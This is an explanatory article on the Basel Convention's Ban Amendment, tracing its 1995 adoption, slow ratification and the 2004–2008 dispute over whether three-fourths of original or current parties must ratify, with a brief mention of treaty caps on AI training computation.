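# Ratification delays of treaty amendments: the Basel Ban Amendment (1995–2019) and limits on AI training

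## How a treaty is amended, and the Basel Convention's rule of 1989

The Ban Amendment is a change to the Basel Convention, the 1989 treaty on international movements of hazardous waste. It forbids a group of mostly rich countries from exporting hazardous waste to any country outside the group. The treaty's member states adopted the amendment by consensus on 22 September 1995, the date on the certified copy in the UK government's *Amendment to the Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements* (2024). It took effect on 5 December 2019. For the twenty-four years in between, it bound no state as treaty law, not even those that had already consented to it.

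Some delay is normal, because governments first agree on an amendment's wording and each must then obtain consent at home before the amendment can bind it. The Basel case also involved a dispute over counting, because the amendment needed the consent of three-fourths of the member states and the Convention's text left unclear which member states to count. Newer agreements could use the same kind of procedure, including proposed treaties that would cap the computation used to train AI systems. Such a cap might need revising within a year or two.

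### The treaty and its consent procedure

Governments adopted the Basel Convention on 22 March 1989. It entered into force on 5 May 1992, ninety days after the twentieth state or organisation formally joined, according to the convention's *Text of the Convention* page. It covers hazardous wastes, and some others such as household refuse, that cross a border for disposal or recycling.

The original Convention did not forbid this trade between its members, but Article 6 required prior informed consent for each shipment. The exporting country, or the exporter under its supervision, sends a written notice describing the waste and its destination to the authorities of the importing country and of any country on the route. The importing country replies in writing that it agrees, agrees with conditions, refuses, or needs more information. The exporting country may not let the shipment start until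 the exporter has written consent and confirmation of a contract requiring the receiving firm to handle the waste in an environmentally sound way. A document travels with the waste, and the receiving firm reports when the waste has arrived and when disposal is complete. A country may also ban all imports of such waste, as Egypt declared it had, and the other members must then stop exporting it there.

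Under prior informed consent, the importing country decides whether to accept a shipment. The Ban Amendment removes that choice when the exporter is a listed country, which must stop the shipment even if the importing government would welcome it. According to the Basel Convention secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, the ban covers hazardous waste for reuse, recycling or recovery as well as waste for final disposal. The listed countries, set out in a new Annex VII, are the members of the OECD (the organisation of mostly wealthy industrial economies), the members of the European Community (now the EU), and Liechtenstein.

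### From proposal to entry into force

Changes to the main text of the Convention follow Article 17, which the secretariat summarises on the Basel Convention's *Amendments* page. Only a party (a state or organisation that has joined the treaty) may propose an amendment. The secretariat must send the proposed text to all parties at least six months before they consider it at the Conference of the Parties (COP), their regular meeting.

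The COP then adopts the amendment, which settles its final wording. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote as a last resort, and the amendment passes if three-fourths of the parties "present and voting" support it. Only yes and no votes count, so if 100 parties are present and 20 abstain, the amendment needs 60 of the other 80 votes.

Adopting an amendment does not bind any state to it. Each government then follows the procedure its constitution requires, which in many countries includes a vote in parliament. This procedure can take a long time even when the government supports the amendment. Austria supported technical changes to the Convention's annexes in 1998 but could not accept them until its parliament had approved them, so it filed a temporary objection on what it called "purely technical grounds". i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*,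 a collection of treaty texts and declarations, dates that notice to 30 October 1998 and Austria's acceptance to 26 October 1999, almost a year later. Austria was by then already applying the relevant lists under European law.

When the domestic steps are complete, the government signs an instrument of ratification and deposits it with the depositary, the office that receives and counts such documents. For the Basel Convention this is the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Treaties also call this step acceptance or approval, and "ratification" here covers all three. ITCILO's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* explains that the deposit establishes a state's consent to be bound, unless the treaty has a different rule. A parliament's approval therefore has no effect on the international count until the instrument reaches the depositary, who checks its form and notifies the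 other parties.

The last step is entry into force, which happens ninety days after the depositary receives enough instruments. The amendment then binds the parties that have ratified it. A party that ratifies later is bound ninety days after it deposits its own instrument.

### Whom an amendment binds

Article 40 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets rules for amending multilateral treaties. They apply where a treaty has no amendment rules of its own. Every state that has joined the treaty has the right to be told of a proposed amendment and to take part in negotiating it. Under paragraph 4, an amending agreement does not bind an existing party that does not join it (text from the case-law database of the Institute for Human Rights and Development in Africa).

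This splits one treaty into two sets of obligations. If states A and B ratify an amendment and state C does not, the amended treaty applies between A and B. The old text still governs between A and C, because it is the only version both have accepted. Paragraph 5 covers a state D that joins after the amendment is in force. Unless D declares otherwise, it becomes a party to the amended treaty and, in its dealings with C, to the old version.

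The United Nations' 2003 handbook on the final clauses of treaties attributes this rule to states' general reluctance to be bound by changes they have not accepted. The handbook also acknowledges that the rule can cause problems. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child agreed to enlarge that treaty's supervising committee from ten members to eighteen. The amendment entered into force in November 2002, and on a strict reading it bound only the states that had ratified it, so the committee would have had eighteen members for some states and ten for the rest. The parties avoided this by treating the amendment as binding on all of them.

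A treaty's drafters can choose a different rule. Amendments to the Charter of the United Nations bind all members once two-thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified. Treaties that set up international organisations often work this way, since an organisation needs the same rules for all its members. The Basel Convention follows the ordinary principle that an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. A listed country that declines to ratify the Ban Amendment keeps its right under the treaty to export with the importing country's consent, however many others have ratified.

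An amendment can therefore bind only the states that consent to it, but a treaty also needs a threshold of consents to determine when the amendment takes effect. If neither the treaty nor the amendment sets a rule for this, the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all the negotiating states. Article 17 of the Basel Convention set the threshold at three-fourths so that amendments could take effect sooner than under unanimity.

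### The missing total in Article 17

Under paragraph 5 of Article 17, an amendment enters into force on the ninetieth day after the depositary has received instruments of ratification from "at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted" the amendment.

Taken literally, the condition sets no real threshold. Let R be the number of parties that have ratified and N the total from which the fraction is taken, so that the condition is R ≥ ¾N. If N is the number of parties "who accepted" the amendment, then N equals R and the condition becomes R ≥ ¾R, so a single ratification would bring the amendment into force. The drafters must have meant the fraction to have an effect, so N has to be some larger number, but the paragraph mentions no other total.

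Article 17 does not specify which states make up the total used to calculate the percentage, or when to count them. Lawyers in the UN's Office of Legal Affairs pointed out both gaps in 2004, in advice that the Basel Convention secretariat has published in extracts. The date matters because the number of parties can grow. If a convention has 100 parties when they adopt an amendment, three-fourths of them is 75. If 40 more states join during ratification, three-fourths of the new total is 105, which is more than the entire original membership. Whether the target stays at 75 or rises to 105 depends on the counting date, which the Basel parties would argue over for years.

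The 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer has an amendment clause almost identical to Basel's, except that it sets the threshold at three-fourths "of the parties to this Convention". That wording avoids the absurdity of the Basel clause read literally. The similarity suggests that the Basel negotiators worked from the ozone text or a common model, but the UN lawyers found nothing in the negotiating records that helped them interpret the Basel clause. The ozone clause still does not specify a date for counting the parties. Clauses reproduced in the United Nations handbook show that this omission was common.

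| Treaty and clause | Fraction | Total stated | Date of counting stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture (1984), Art. 29(2) | two-thirds | parties to the convention | no |
| Ozone layer convention (1985), Art. 9(5) | three-fourths | parties to the convention | no |
| Basel Convention (1989), Art. 17(5) | three-fourths | "Parties who accepted them" | no |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998), Art. 121(4) | seven-eighths | parties to the statute | no |
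| Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of that court (2002), Art. 36(5) | two-thirds | parties to the agreement | yes: the date the amendment was adopted |

The handbook recommends the last of these forms or a fixed number of ratifications. The Basel negotiators used a fixed number for the Convention itself, which needed twenty instruments to enter into force, however many states had signed. For votes at the COP, they used the phrase "present and voting", which specifies both whom to count and when. Only the clause on ratifying amendments has neither a fixed number nor wording that specifies whom to count and when.

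Printed versions of paragraph 5 differ. The secretariat's own pages use the phrase with "accepted them", which is the wording the parties later argued about, while the i-law collection has a different wording. A depositary record, United Nations (1994), shows that the Secretary-General corrected the Arabic, Chinese, English and Spanish originals of the Convention in 1994, after ninety days in which no state objected. The parties had no earlier case to guide them, because the Ban Amendment is the only change to the main text that the COP has ever adopted, according to the Basel Convention's *Proposed amendments* page. That page also lists one proposal still under consideration, from Russia, to alter the paragraph on how an importing country replies to a notice.

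### Technical annexes and the opt-out procedure

Much of the Convention's practical content is in its annexes, which include the lists that determine which wastes count as hazardous. The Convention restricts annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters, and Article 18 sets an easier procedure for amending them. As with other amendments, a party makes a proposal six months ahead, and the COP adopts it by consensus or, failing that, by a three-fourths vote. But parties do not then have to ratify it. The depositary notifies them of the change, and each has six months to declare in writing that it cannot accept it. After the six months, the change takes effect for every party that has not objected. A party that has objected can later withdraw its objection and come under the new annex, as Austria did.

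This is an opt-out procedure, and it mainly affects governments that do nothing. If 40 of a treaty's 100 parties approve a change promptly and the other 60 never respond, under Article 17 the change does not enter into force, even for the 40 that approved it. Under Article 18 it binds all 100 after six months. A government that disagrees can still object and stay outside, as Canada, China and Turkey did when the COP changed the annexes on plastic waste in 2019. Article 18 also has no approval fraction to calculate, so the question of which parties to count cannot arise.

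Annex VII, the list of countries that the ban restrains, could not take this faster route. Under paragraph 4 of Article 18, an annex that involves an amendment to the Convention itself cannot enter into force before that amendment does. The prohibition that applies to the listed countries is in Article 4A, a new article of the main text. The parties adopted the article and the annex together as one amendment under Article 17, so the list could not take effect before the ban.

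## 1994 to 2003: the export ban is adopted and slowly ratified

The Group of 77 (G-77), the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the United Nations, asked for an export ban at COP-1 in Uruguay in December 1992, about seven months after the Convention entered into force. COP-2, held in Geneva from 21 to 25 March 1994, granted the request by consensus in decision II/12.

### Decision II/12 and its legal force

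The decision immediately prohibited all exports of hazardous waste for final disposal from OECD to non-OECD states. Exports for recycling or recovery could continue until 31 December 1997. Until then, a non-OECD country that wanted such waste was supposed to tell the secretariat which kinds and quantities it would accept, which recycling process it would use and where the residues would end up.

Some of the governments that agreed to this had wanted something weaker. John Gummer, the UK environment secretary, told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1994) that the UK had wanted to stop exports to countries that could not manage the waste safely, but also to protect the trade with countries that chose to import hazardous waste for recovery. The UK and its European and OECD partners gave way because the G-77 countries were unanimous that a ban was the best protection.

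It was unclear whether decision II/12 was binding, because the Convention's main text still allowed the trade and the decision had not gone through the Article 17 procedure for changing that text. *Basel Convention on Transboundary Movement of Hazardous Wastes* (Sundram, 1997) says the decision was turned into an amendment because of doubts about its enforceability. *Toxic Waste Trade Ban Firms Up* (Raghavan, 1995), a news report from Geneva, described II/12 as a political decision of the COP and not a ban under the Convention.

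At COP-3, by contrast, Malaysia considered II/12 binding on all parties, and Brazil argued that the Convention, its annexes and the COP's decisions all bound states equally, according to the Basel Convention Secretariat's *Decisions and Report Adopted by the Third Meeting of the Conference* (1995). The Convention allows the COP to undertake "any additional action that may be required" for its purposes, but does not settle in that clause whether such an action binds a party that disagrees with it. Brazil reasoned that if II/12 was already binding, repeating it as an amendment was worthwhile only if the text was perfect. It wanted the parties to finish defining hazardous waste by September 1997.

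The Nordic countries had proposed an amendment at COP-2, according to Sundram. By COP-3 the parties had two proposals for a new Article 4A, one of them from the European Community.

### What the amendment says

The parties adopted the amendment on 22 September 1995 as decision III/1. The certified text, the United Nations' *Amendment to the Basel Convention* (1995), has three parts. One is a new preamble paragraph that justifies the ban on the grounds that shipments of hazardous waste, "especially to developing countries", have a high risk of not meeting the Convention's requirement for environmentally sound management.

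The new Article 4A contains the prohibition. Paragraph 1 requires each party listed in Annex VII to prohibit all exports of hazardous waste for final disposal to states outside the list. Final disposal means the operations in Annex IV A of the Convention, such as landfill, incineration and permanent storage. Paragraph 2 covers exports for the recovery operations in Annex IV B, such as reclaiming solvents or recycling metals. It required listed parties to phase out these exports by 31 December 1997 and to prohibit them from that date.

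Paragraph 2 covers fewer wastes than paragraph 1. It applies only to wastes hazardous under the Convention's lists, which combine 45 categories of waste with 14 hazardous characteristics, such as toxic, flammable or corrosive. A country may class other wastes as hazardous under its national law, but paragraph 2 does not stop anyone from sending those for recycling. To keep them out, the country has to refuse consent to each shipment or ban their import. Costa Rica reserved its position on the amendment for this reason. The last sentence of paragraph 2 adds that the ban does not apply unless the waste is "characterized as hazardous under the Convention". This gave scrap dealers some reassurance, although the parties had not yet agreed which wastes met that description. In the same text, the Basel Convention's *Decision III/1* (1995), they told their Technical Working Group to continue its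 work on the lists.

The third part is Annex VII, which reads in full: "Parties and other States which are members of OECD, EC, Liechtenstein." The words "other States" put the United States on the list, because it was an OECD member that had not joined the Convention. But Article 4A binds only parties, so the United States had no duties under it. The article also places no duty on importing countries, and it leaves trade between two listed countries, or between two unlisted ones, under the older consent rules.

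The Basel Convention (1995) press release described the ban on exports for disposal as having "immediate effect", although no party had yet ratified the amendment. The text set a deadline of 31 December 1997, but nobody knew when the amendment itself would enter into force.

### The case for the ban

Support for the ban came out of the dumping scandals of the 1980s. Gutierrez (2014), who founded a Philippine group that campaigns for the ban, describes two of them in *International Environmental Justice on Hold*. The ship Khian Sea carried 14,000 tons of incinerator ash from Pennsylvania. After New Jersey and six countries refused the ash, the crew left part of it in Haiti and probably dumped the rest at sea. In the other case, an Italian businessman illegally shipped 4,000 tonnes of chemical waste to Koko, Nigeria, over eighteen months.

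Exporters had a strong financial motive. The average cost of toxic waste disposal in US landfills rose from $15 a ton in 1980 to $250 in 1988, according to a newspaper report that Sundram cites. India Environment Portal's *Deadly generosity* (1997) put the cost of destroying a tonne of hazardous waste in rich countries at $1,000 to $8,000, and the cost of exporting it at about a tenth of that.

Supporters argued that prior informed consent could not restrain such a profitable trade. Gutierrez points out that the Convention requires waste to go to an adequate facility but does not specify who checks the facility or how. A corrupt official can sell consent, and a poor government may give it because it needs the money. According to Raghavan, more than 100 countries had banned hazardous waste imports by 1995, but traders evaded the bans by mislabelling the waste. By the time the authorities noticed,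 the firms at both ends might have disappeared. An export ban would make the exporting country's authorities responsible for stopping the shipment.

The ban on exports for recycling was more contested than the ban on exports for final disposal. Campaigners considered recycling a loophole, and Basel Action Network's *The Basel Ban Amendment* (2000) explains why. The paper quotes an OECD study which found that recyclers can typically extract only 10–20% of certain filter dusts. The rest, often still hazardous, goes to landfill in the importing country, so these shipments are largely exports for disposal. The group also noted that 133 of the 1,194 worst toxic sites on the US government's clean-up list in 1998 were current or former hazardous-waste recycling plants. This figure is limited as evidence because it doesn't show what share of recycling plants became toxic sites. The group also argued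 that a company that can export its waste cheaply has less reason to reduce it.

### The case against it

Canada accepted the ban on exports for final disposal but made the most detailed objection to banning exports for recycling. It told COP-3 that recycling was a necessary part of sustainable development and that nobody yet knew which recyclable materials the ban would cover. It therefore called a binding amendment "premature". Australia and New Zealand had similar concerns, and Australia stressed Article 11 of the Convention, which allows countries to make separate agreements on waste shipments. South Korea asked the parties to respect the importing country's sovereign right to decide.

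Industry groups at COP-3 argued that some developing countries could recycle hazardous waste safely. One representative warned that a ban would close recycling plants and that their workers would not find other jobs. Greenpeace replied that this concern was partly mistaken, because the Convention, and therefore the ban, did not cover uncontaminated scrap metal.

Some developing countries were worried too. Sundram writes that India, Brazil, China and Nigeria believed a ban on recyclable waste would slow their industrial development. Indian officials told Raghavan that they favoured the ban but wanted wording to protect imports of scrap without hazardous characteristics. Otherwise, they said, Indian firms would have to buy newly mined metal from OECD countries at higher prices.

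Accounts of the US position differ. Raghavan reported that the United States was lobbying governments against the ban, arguing in part that it might break world trade rules by restricting exports from OECD countries but not trade among other countries. Sundram, a lawyer at the US Environmental Protection Agency writing in a personal capacity, thought the Clinton administration objected less to a ban than to its vague scope. The head of his agency had said in 1994 that sending hazardous waste abroad "has to stop". Sundram thought the parties had acted in "unseemly haste". He suggested less restrictive measures, such as a joint environmental impact statement by exporter and importer before any shipment, and a United Nations inspection team.

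The two sides disagreed about what "environmentally sound management" means. Opponents of the ban thought it depended mainly on the plant that receives the waste, so a country with a good plant should be free to import. Basel Action Network argued that it starts with the exporting country, because the Convention requires each party to minimise its waste, to have its own disposal facilities as far as possible, and to keep exports low. On that view, a modern smelter in Brazil does not justify shipping waste there from Germany, which could build the same smelter at home. Better data on recycling plants in developing countries might have changed the minds of some opponents, but it would have done little to settle this argument.

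### The last hour of COP-3

COP-3 set up a separate group to negotiate the amendment, and the talks ran to the final afternoon. Greenpeace had urged the parties to vote if they could not reach consensus. The opponents probably could not have won a vote. The Basel Convention Secretariat lists 82 parties as represented, counting the European Community as one, so if all had voted, opponents would have needed 21 votes to prevent a three-fourths majority. Greenpeace named six governments as trying to stop the ban (Australia, the United States, New Zealand, Canada, India and South Korea), and the United States had no vote.

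Raghavan describes how the consensus came about. Bakary Kante of Senegal, who was presiding, introduced a draft that some delegates did not have. He said the secretariat would read it aloud, but brought down his gavel and declared it adopted before anyone had read it. He ignored the protests until Japan asked how the secretariat expected to receive voluntary funds when it ran meetings this way. Kante apologised, called a short recess and let a few delegations state their reservations. He then put the decision to the meeting again, adding that the interpreters were about to leave, and nobody objected.

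Then several of the governments that had kept quiet put their disagreement on record. Canada said it could not consider ratifying until the technical group had settled the definitions. Russia complained that the final wording was much broader than the draft the secretariat had circulated, and that the parties had too little time to study it, contrary to Article 17. It announced that it could not accept the amendment and did not consider itself bound. This had little legal effect, since Russia could decline to ratify.

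### Ratifications to the end of 2003

Finland was the first to ratify, on 5 September 1996, almost a year after adoption. The table lists the later ratifications in order, using dates from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Basel Convention*. It omits Sierra Leone, whose listed date of June 2000 is almost certainly an error for 2020.

| Year | Ratifications, in order of date | Total at year end |
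|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Finland | 1 |
| 1997 | Norway, Spain, Luxembourg, Denmark, Sweden, European Community, United Kingdom | 8 |
| 1998 | Ecuador, Paraguay, Slovakia, Panama | 12 |
| 1999 | Sri Lanka, Uruguay, Andorra, Austria, Tunisia | 17 |
| 2000 | Trinidad and Tobago, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Cyprus, Portugal | 22 |
| 2001 | Netherlands, Gambia, China, Estonia, Malaysia | 27 |
| 2002 | Saint Lucia, Qatar, Germany, Romania, Tanzania, Switzerland, Serbia, Brunei | 35 |
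| 2003 | Poland, Liechtenstein, Belgium, Turkey, Ethiopia, Lithuania, France, Latvia | 43 |

When the phase-out deadline passed on 31 December 1997, only eight parties had ratified, all of them European. Ecuador became the first developing country to ratify on 6 March 1998, more than two years after the G-77 won the text it wanted.

### Why consensus did not lead to ratification

The EU's own members show how much of the delay came from procedure and low priority. The European Community ratified on 30 September 1997, and EU legislation applied the ban to all fifteen states that were members in 1995, whether they had ratified or not. Only six of the fifteen had ratified by the end of 1997, and twelve by the end of 2003. Greece, Ireland and Italy took until 2009 or 2010. Germany may have had other reasons for waiting until 2002, since India Environment Portal named it among the countries that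 profited from the trade and would try to prevent ratification. For most of the others, ratifying would have changed little in practice, so it was easy to put off.

Developing countries had even less reason to hurry. Article 4A restricts only the countries in Annex VII, so when Ecuador ratified, it took on no new duty, gained no immediate protection, and only added one to the count of ratifications. A government that had already banned imports, or that agreed with Malaysia that II/12 was binding, could reasonably think the matter was settled. This probably explains why the Dutch list, which runs into 2024, includes neither Senegal, whose delegate presided over the amendment's adoption, nor the Philippines, which spoke in its favour.

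Opponents let the text pass but did not ratify it. The parties changed the Convention's technical annexes in 1998, and by 2000 Basel Action Network counted the new waste definitions among the Convention's main achievements. Canada had said it was waiting for those definitions, yet it does not appear on the Dutch list, and neither do Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea or Russia. Basel Action Network wrote in 2000 that Canada, the United States and Australia were trying to let more countries into Annex VII if they met technical criteria. The group feared that poorer countries would be pressured to join Annex VII and so become legal destinations for waste again.

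The amendment was also easier to oppose through ratification than in a vote. About 21 governments would have had to vote no in public to stop the text at COP-3. If the ratification threshold were based on the 82 parties present, 21 of them could keep the amendment out of force by doing nothing, whether they objected to it or had not got round to ratifying it.

### Where the figure of 62 came from

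The early working assumption was that the amendment needed 62 ratifications to enter into force. That figure is almost certainly based on the 82 parties represented at COP-3, because 82 is the only whole number whose three-fourths (61.5) rounds up to 62. It fits one reading of Article 17's reference to parties "who accepted" an amendment, in which a party accepts by joining the consensus at the meeting.

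That reading also has problems. Russia attended the meeting but said it could not accept the text, and excluding it would give a total of 81 and a target of 61. Parties that missed the meeting would not count, although they were equally members of the Convention.

Sources gave other totals for the number of parties and the ratifications needed. India Environment Portal reported in January 1997 that the ban needed ratification by 63 of 84 states, including 24 OECD countries, though Article 17 contains no OECD requirement. The Basel Convention press release gave the membership as 91 countries plus the European Community, and three-fourths of 92 is 69. Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box* later counted 87 parties at the time of adoption, which makes the target 66.

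The choice of total also affects which ratifications count. The 43 ratifications at the end of 2003 were 19 short of 62, and at the recent pace of eight a year the gap would have closed in two or three more years. But nine of the 43 came from states that were not among the 82 parties at COP-3 (Paraguay, Andorra, Tunisia, Bulgaria, Gambia, Serbia, Brunei, Ethiopia and Lithuania). If the 62 had to come from those 82 parties, only 34 ratifications counted and the amendment still needed 28 more.

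## 2004 to 2008: the dispute over which parties to count

By early 2004 the Basel Convention secretariat had received several letters from parties and other bodies that disagreed about what Article 17 required. The secretariat asked the UN Office of Legal Affairs, which does the Secretary-General's work as depositary, how many ratifications the amendment needed and whose counted.

### The legal advice of 2004

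In a memorandum of 8 March 2004, the Office answered that 120 ratifications were needed, nearly twice the 62 that most people had assumed. The Basel Convention secretariat has published extracts that show how the lawyers reached that number.

The lawyers started from the fact that Article 17 specifies neither the total number of parties to use nor the date for counting them. Where a treaty does not address these points or is ambiguous about them, the Secretary-General, as depositary, counts the parties at the moment a state deposits its ratification. The lawyers called this the "current time approach". The total then includes states that joined the treaty after the amendment was adopted, and those states' ratifications count too. The alternative, the "fixed time approach", counts the parties on the date of adoption. The lawyers thought the depositary could use it only when the treaty itself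 names that date. Article 17 does not, so they considered the depositary "bound" to use the current time approach.

The Convention had 159 parties at the time. Three-fourths of 159 is 119.25, so the 120th ratification would start the ninety-day wait. If more states joined first, the depositary would have to recalculate.

The secretariat then asked for a formal legal opinion that it could pass on to the parties. The Office confirmed the memorandum in a letter of 5 May 2004. It explained that it had no precedent to follow, because the Ban Amendment was the only amendment to the Convention that the Secretary-General had received, and that neither the wording of the clause nor the negotiating records helped to interpret it.

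The lawyers found no evidence of whether the drafters of 1989 wanted the total to grow, and they applied the rule that the depositary uses for other treaties. In the memorandum they also said that the current-time approach "should be adopted" for amendments to the Convention, but the published extracts give no reason for this view. In February 2007 the Office added that the depositary would defer to any interpretation the parties formally agreed on.

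### The two approaches as formulas

Under the fixed-time approach, let N₀ be the number of original parties and A the number of those parties that have ratified. The condition for entry into force is:

A ≥ ¾ × N₀

Under the current-time approach, let N be the number of all parties on the day a ratification arrives, and R the number of all parties that have ratified by then. The condition is:

R ≥ ¾ × N

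N₀ is fixed, while N rises whenever a state joins the convention. If that state then ratifies the amendment, R rises by one and A stays the same.

Basel Action Network counts 87 original parties. Three-fourths of 87 is 65.25, so the fixed-time approach requires 66 ratifications from that group. Documents from the period usually give 82 parties and 62 ratifications. A cable from US diplomats to Washington, *Cop9 Basel Convention On Hazardous Wastes, June 23-27, 2008* (Scoop, 2008), gives 82 as the number of parties at adoption. The count of 82 leaves out the parties that were absent from COP-3.

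The current-time number must be recalculated for each date. The table's membership and ratification figures for 2006 and 2008 come from *5th Session of the Open-ended Working Group of the Basel Convention (OEWG5)* (2006) and *9th Meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP9)* (2008), both published by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental negotiations.

| Date | All parties (N) | ¾ × N | Ratifications needed | Ratifications received | Still missing |
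|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 159 | 119.25 | 120 | 43 (end of 2003) | 77 |
| April 2006 | 162 | 121.5 | 122 | 61 | 61 |
| June 2008 | 170 | 127.5 | 128 | 63 | 65 |

Two more parties ratified the amendment between April 2006 and June 2008, but it moved further from entry into force because eight states joined the Convention in the same period. Their joining raised the number of ratifications needed by six.

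Because three-fourths of the parties must ratify, every four accessions raise the number of ratifications needed by three. With 159 parties, 120 ratifications are needed. The 160th party leaves that number at 120, and the next three raise it to 121, 122 and 123. Each new party adds an average of 0.75 to the number needed, so the gap between ratifications needed and received shrinks by 0.25 if the party also ratifies the amendment and grows by 0.75 if it does not. Accessions therefore bring entry into force closer only if more than three in four new parties ratify.

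In June 2008 the amendment was between 15 and 27 ratifications short of the 66 it needed under the fixed-time approach, and 65 short under the current-time approach. Some time after 2011, Basel Action Network counted 75 ratifications, 51 of them from original parties. Twelve of the 75 had arrived since June 2008, but the published figures don't show how many of those came from original parties. If all twelve did, 39 original parties had ratified by June 2008, and if none did, 51 had.

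People also used a third method of counting, probably without noticing. In April 2006, Earth Negotiations Bulletin compared all 61 ratifications with a requirement of 62, as if one more would be enough. This combines the fixed-time total with the current-time rule on whose ratifications count. By that method, the amendment already had enough ratifications, with 63, when COP-9 met in Bali in June 2008. Supporters of the ban did not generally claim this. beSpacific's *United Nations Waste Treaty Postpones Long Awaited Toxic Waste Dumping Ban*, a Basel Action Network news release from the end of the meeting, describes the requirement as 62 "of those that agreed to it in 1995".

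### The words "who accepted them"

The main argument for the fixed-time approach came from the wording of Article 17. In a speech at COP-9 on 24 June 2008, Basel Action Network (2008) told delegates that the article was "not that ambiguous". It asked why the drafters would have written three-fourths "of the Parties who accepted them" if they had simply meant three-fourths of the parties.

This is a fair objection to the current-time approach. Treaty lawyers normally try to give each word some effect, and the current-time approach gives the last three words none. The past tense also suggests that the acceptance had already happened when the counting began. A state that joined the Convention in 2000 can't have accepted the amendment at a meeting in 1995.

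The words "who accepted them" also cause trouble for the fixed-time approach. If they refer to joining the consensus at COP-3, the total is 82, or 81 without Russia. To reach 87, one has to replace them with "that were parties at the time", a phrase the treaty does not contain. The rest of the treaty paragraph refers to a party's "instrument of ratification, approval, formal confirmation or acceptance", which makes acceptance a formal act completed at the depositary's office. On that reading, the clause is circular again.

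A drafting slip would also answer Basel Action Network's question. In the US diplomats' paraphrase, amendments enter into force between the parties "who accepted them" upon ratification by three-fourths of the parties "who accepted them". The first use of the phrase makes sense, since an amendment binds only those who have accepted it. Somebody may have repeated it by mistake where the ozone convention has "the parties to this Convention". There is no proof of this, but it would explain why the second use does not make sense. If it is right, the drafters meant all parties and never thought about the date for counting them, so that date would again depend on the depositary's usual practice.

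Basel Action Network also appealed to how the parties had understood the clause. It said that for years they had spoken only of the fixed-time approach, and that nobody had considered any other. The long use of the figure 62 partly supports this, because that figure makes sense only if the total was fixed in 1995. As late as 2006, Earth Negotiations Bulletin gave 62 as the requirement, though it noted that some parties now thought the number might be higher because of the UN opinion.

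But the evidence for a shared understanding is weak. Before 2004, the figures given for the number of ratifications needed ranged from 62 to 69, and people who used 62 commonly counted ratifications by any party, which the fixed-time approach does not allow. A vague assumption that the total dated from 1995 is not an agreed interpretation. The secretariat had also asked for legal advice because parties were already disagreeing.

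Basel Action Network's later account, *Ban Amendment*, blamed the ban's "detractors" for the claim that the clause was ambiguous. But the UN lawyers, who had no evident stake in the waste trade, also considered it ambiguous in 2004. The ambiguity was real, and the ban's opponents found it useful.

### The depositary's usual practice

The case for the current-time approach relied more on the depositary's role than on the text. A depositary keeps the records for many treaties and needs a method that does not depend on which side has the better argument in each one. If the Secretary-General had chosen the fixed-time approach for the Ban Amendment because most governments seemed to want it, he would have been taking sides in a dispute among the parties. A standing rule for unclear clauses avoids this, and governments can know it in advance.

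The rule governs what the depositary does when the parties have given no instructions. It does not show what the Basel negotiators agreed in 1989, and the lawyers did not claim that it did. In its speech, Basel Action Network called it "misinformation" to tell delegates that the UN's view obliged them to use the current-time approach, because the Office had only described its default method. It said that Norway and the EU had likewise argued earlier in the meeting that the parties were masters of their own Convention and could choose the reading they wanted.

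The speech was correct about the parties' authority, as the Office confirmed in its 2007 letter. It was less accurate about the 2004 advice, in which the lawyers had recommended the current-time approach rather than only describing a default. Still, a recommendation without published reasons carries little weight as an interpretation of Article 17. The advice settled how the depositary would count until the parties decided otherwise, and they had not yet made any decision.

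### Fairness to later parties

Supporters of the current-time approach could also appeal to equality. By June 2008 the Convention had 170 parties. If 87 of them were original parties, the other 83, almost half, had joined later. The fixed-time approach gives those 83 no influence over when an amendment takes effect.

A country that joined the convention in 2000 might have recycling plants that depend on imported waste. Once the amendment is in force, the listed countries that have ratified it must stop supplying those plants, and the importing country will have had no say in when that happens.

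The loss is smaller than it first appears. A later party listed in Annex VII has no duty to stop exporting unless it ratifies. A later party that imports waste never had a right to receive it, because the Convention lets any country stop its exports at any time. The EU had already done so by law, most recently in its 2006 regulation on waste shipments, which EU Monitor summarises. Later parties also knew, or could have known, when they joined that the amendment was pending.

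The fixed-time approach is also unfair to later parties that support the ban. Ethiopia and Lithuania ratified in 2003, but neither was a party at COP-3. Their ratifications bound them once the amendment took effect but could not help bring it into force.

The current-time approach also treats newcomers oddly, but in a different way. A state raises the number of ratifications needed as soon as it joins, before its government has considered the amendment, so in practice it counts as a refusal until it ratifies. The Convention's supporters wanted the ban to take effect and as many countries as possible to join, but every four countries that joined without ratifying the amendment raised the number of ratifications needed by three.

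Which approach is easier to satisfy depends on whether later parties ratify at a higher or lower rate than original parties. If all 83 later parties had ratified by June 2008, the current-time approach would have required only 45 ratifications from the original parties to reach 128, while the fixed-time approach would still have required 66.

Later parties were much less likely to have ratified. Basel Action Network's count implies that between 45% and 59% of the original parties had ratified by June 2008, compared with roughly 14% to 29% of the rest. The second group includes the European Community, whose own ratification Basel Action Network did not count towards entry into force. The fixed-time approach made it much easier for the Ban Amendment to enter into force, because most of the states it left out of the count had not ratified.

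Counting only the 87 original parties also has a weakness, because that group can never grow. If 22 of them decline to ratify, the amendment can never enter into force, even if every other state in the world joins the Convention and ratifies. Under the current-time approach, new parties that ratify can eventually outnumber a fixed group that refuses.

### The rising number

Basel Action Network's most serious charge was that the current-time approach would kill the ban. In its speech, the group said the approach required 130 ratifications, called that requirement "a death sentence", and added that the approach's supporters knew this. The correct figure for 170 parties was 128, which the group used in its news release at the end of the week.

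Whether 128 ratifications were out of reach depends on how fast parties ratified. From the start of 2004 to April 2006, they deposited 18 ratifications, or about eight a year. At that rate, the 65 still missing in June 2008 would have taken about eight years, and somewhat longer if more states joined. But only two parties ratified in the 26 months after April 2006, and at that rate the missing 65 would have taken about seventy years.

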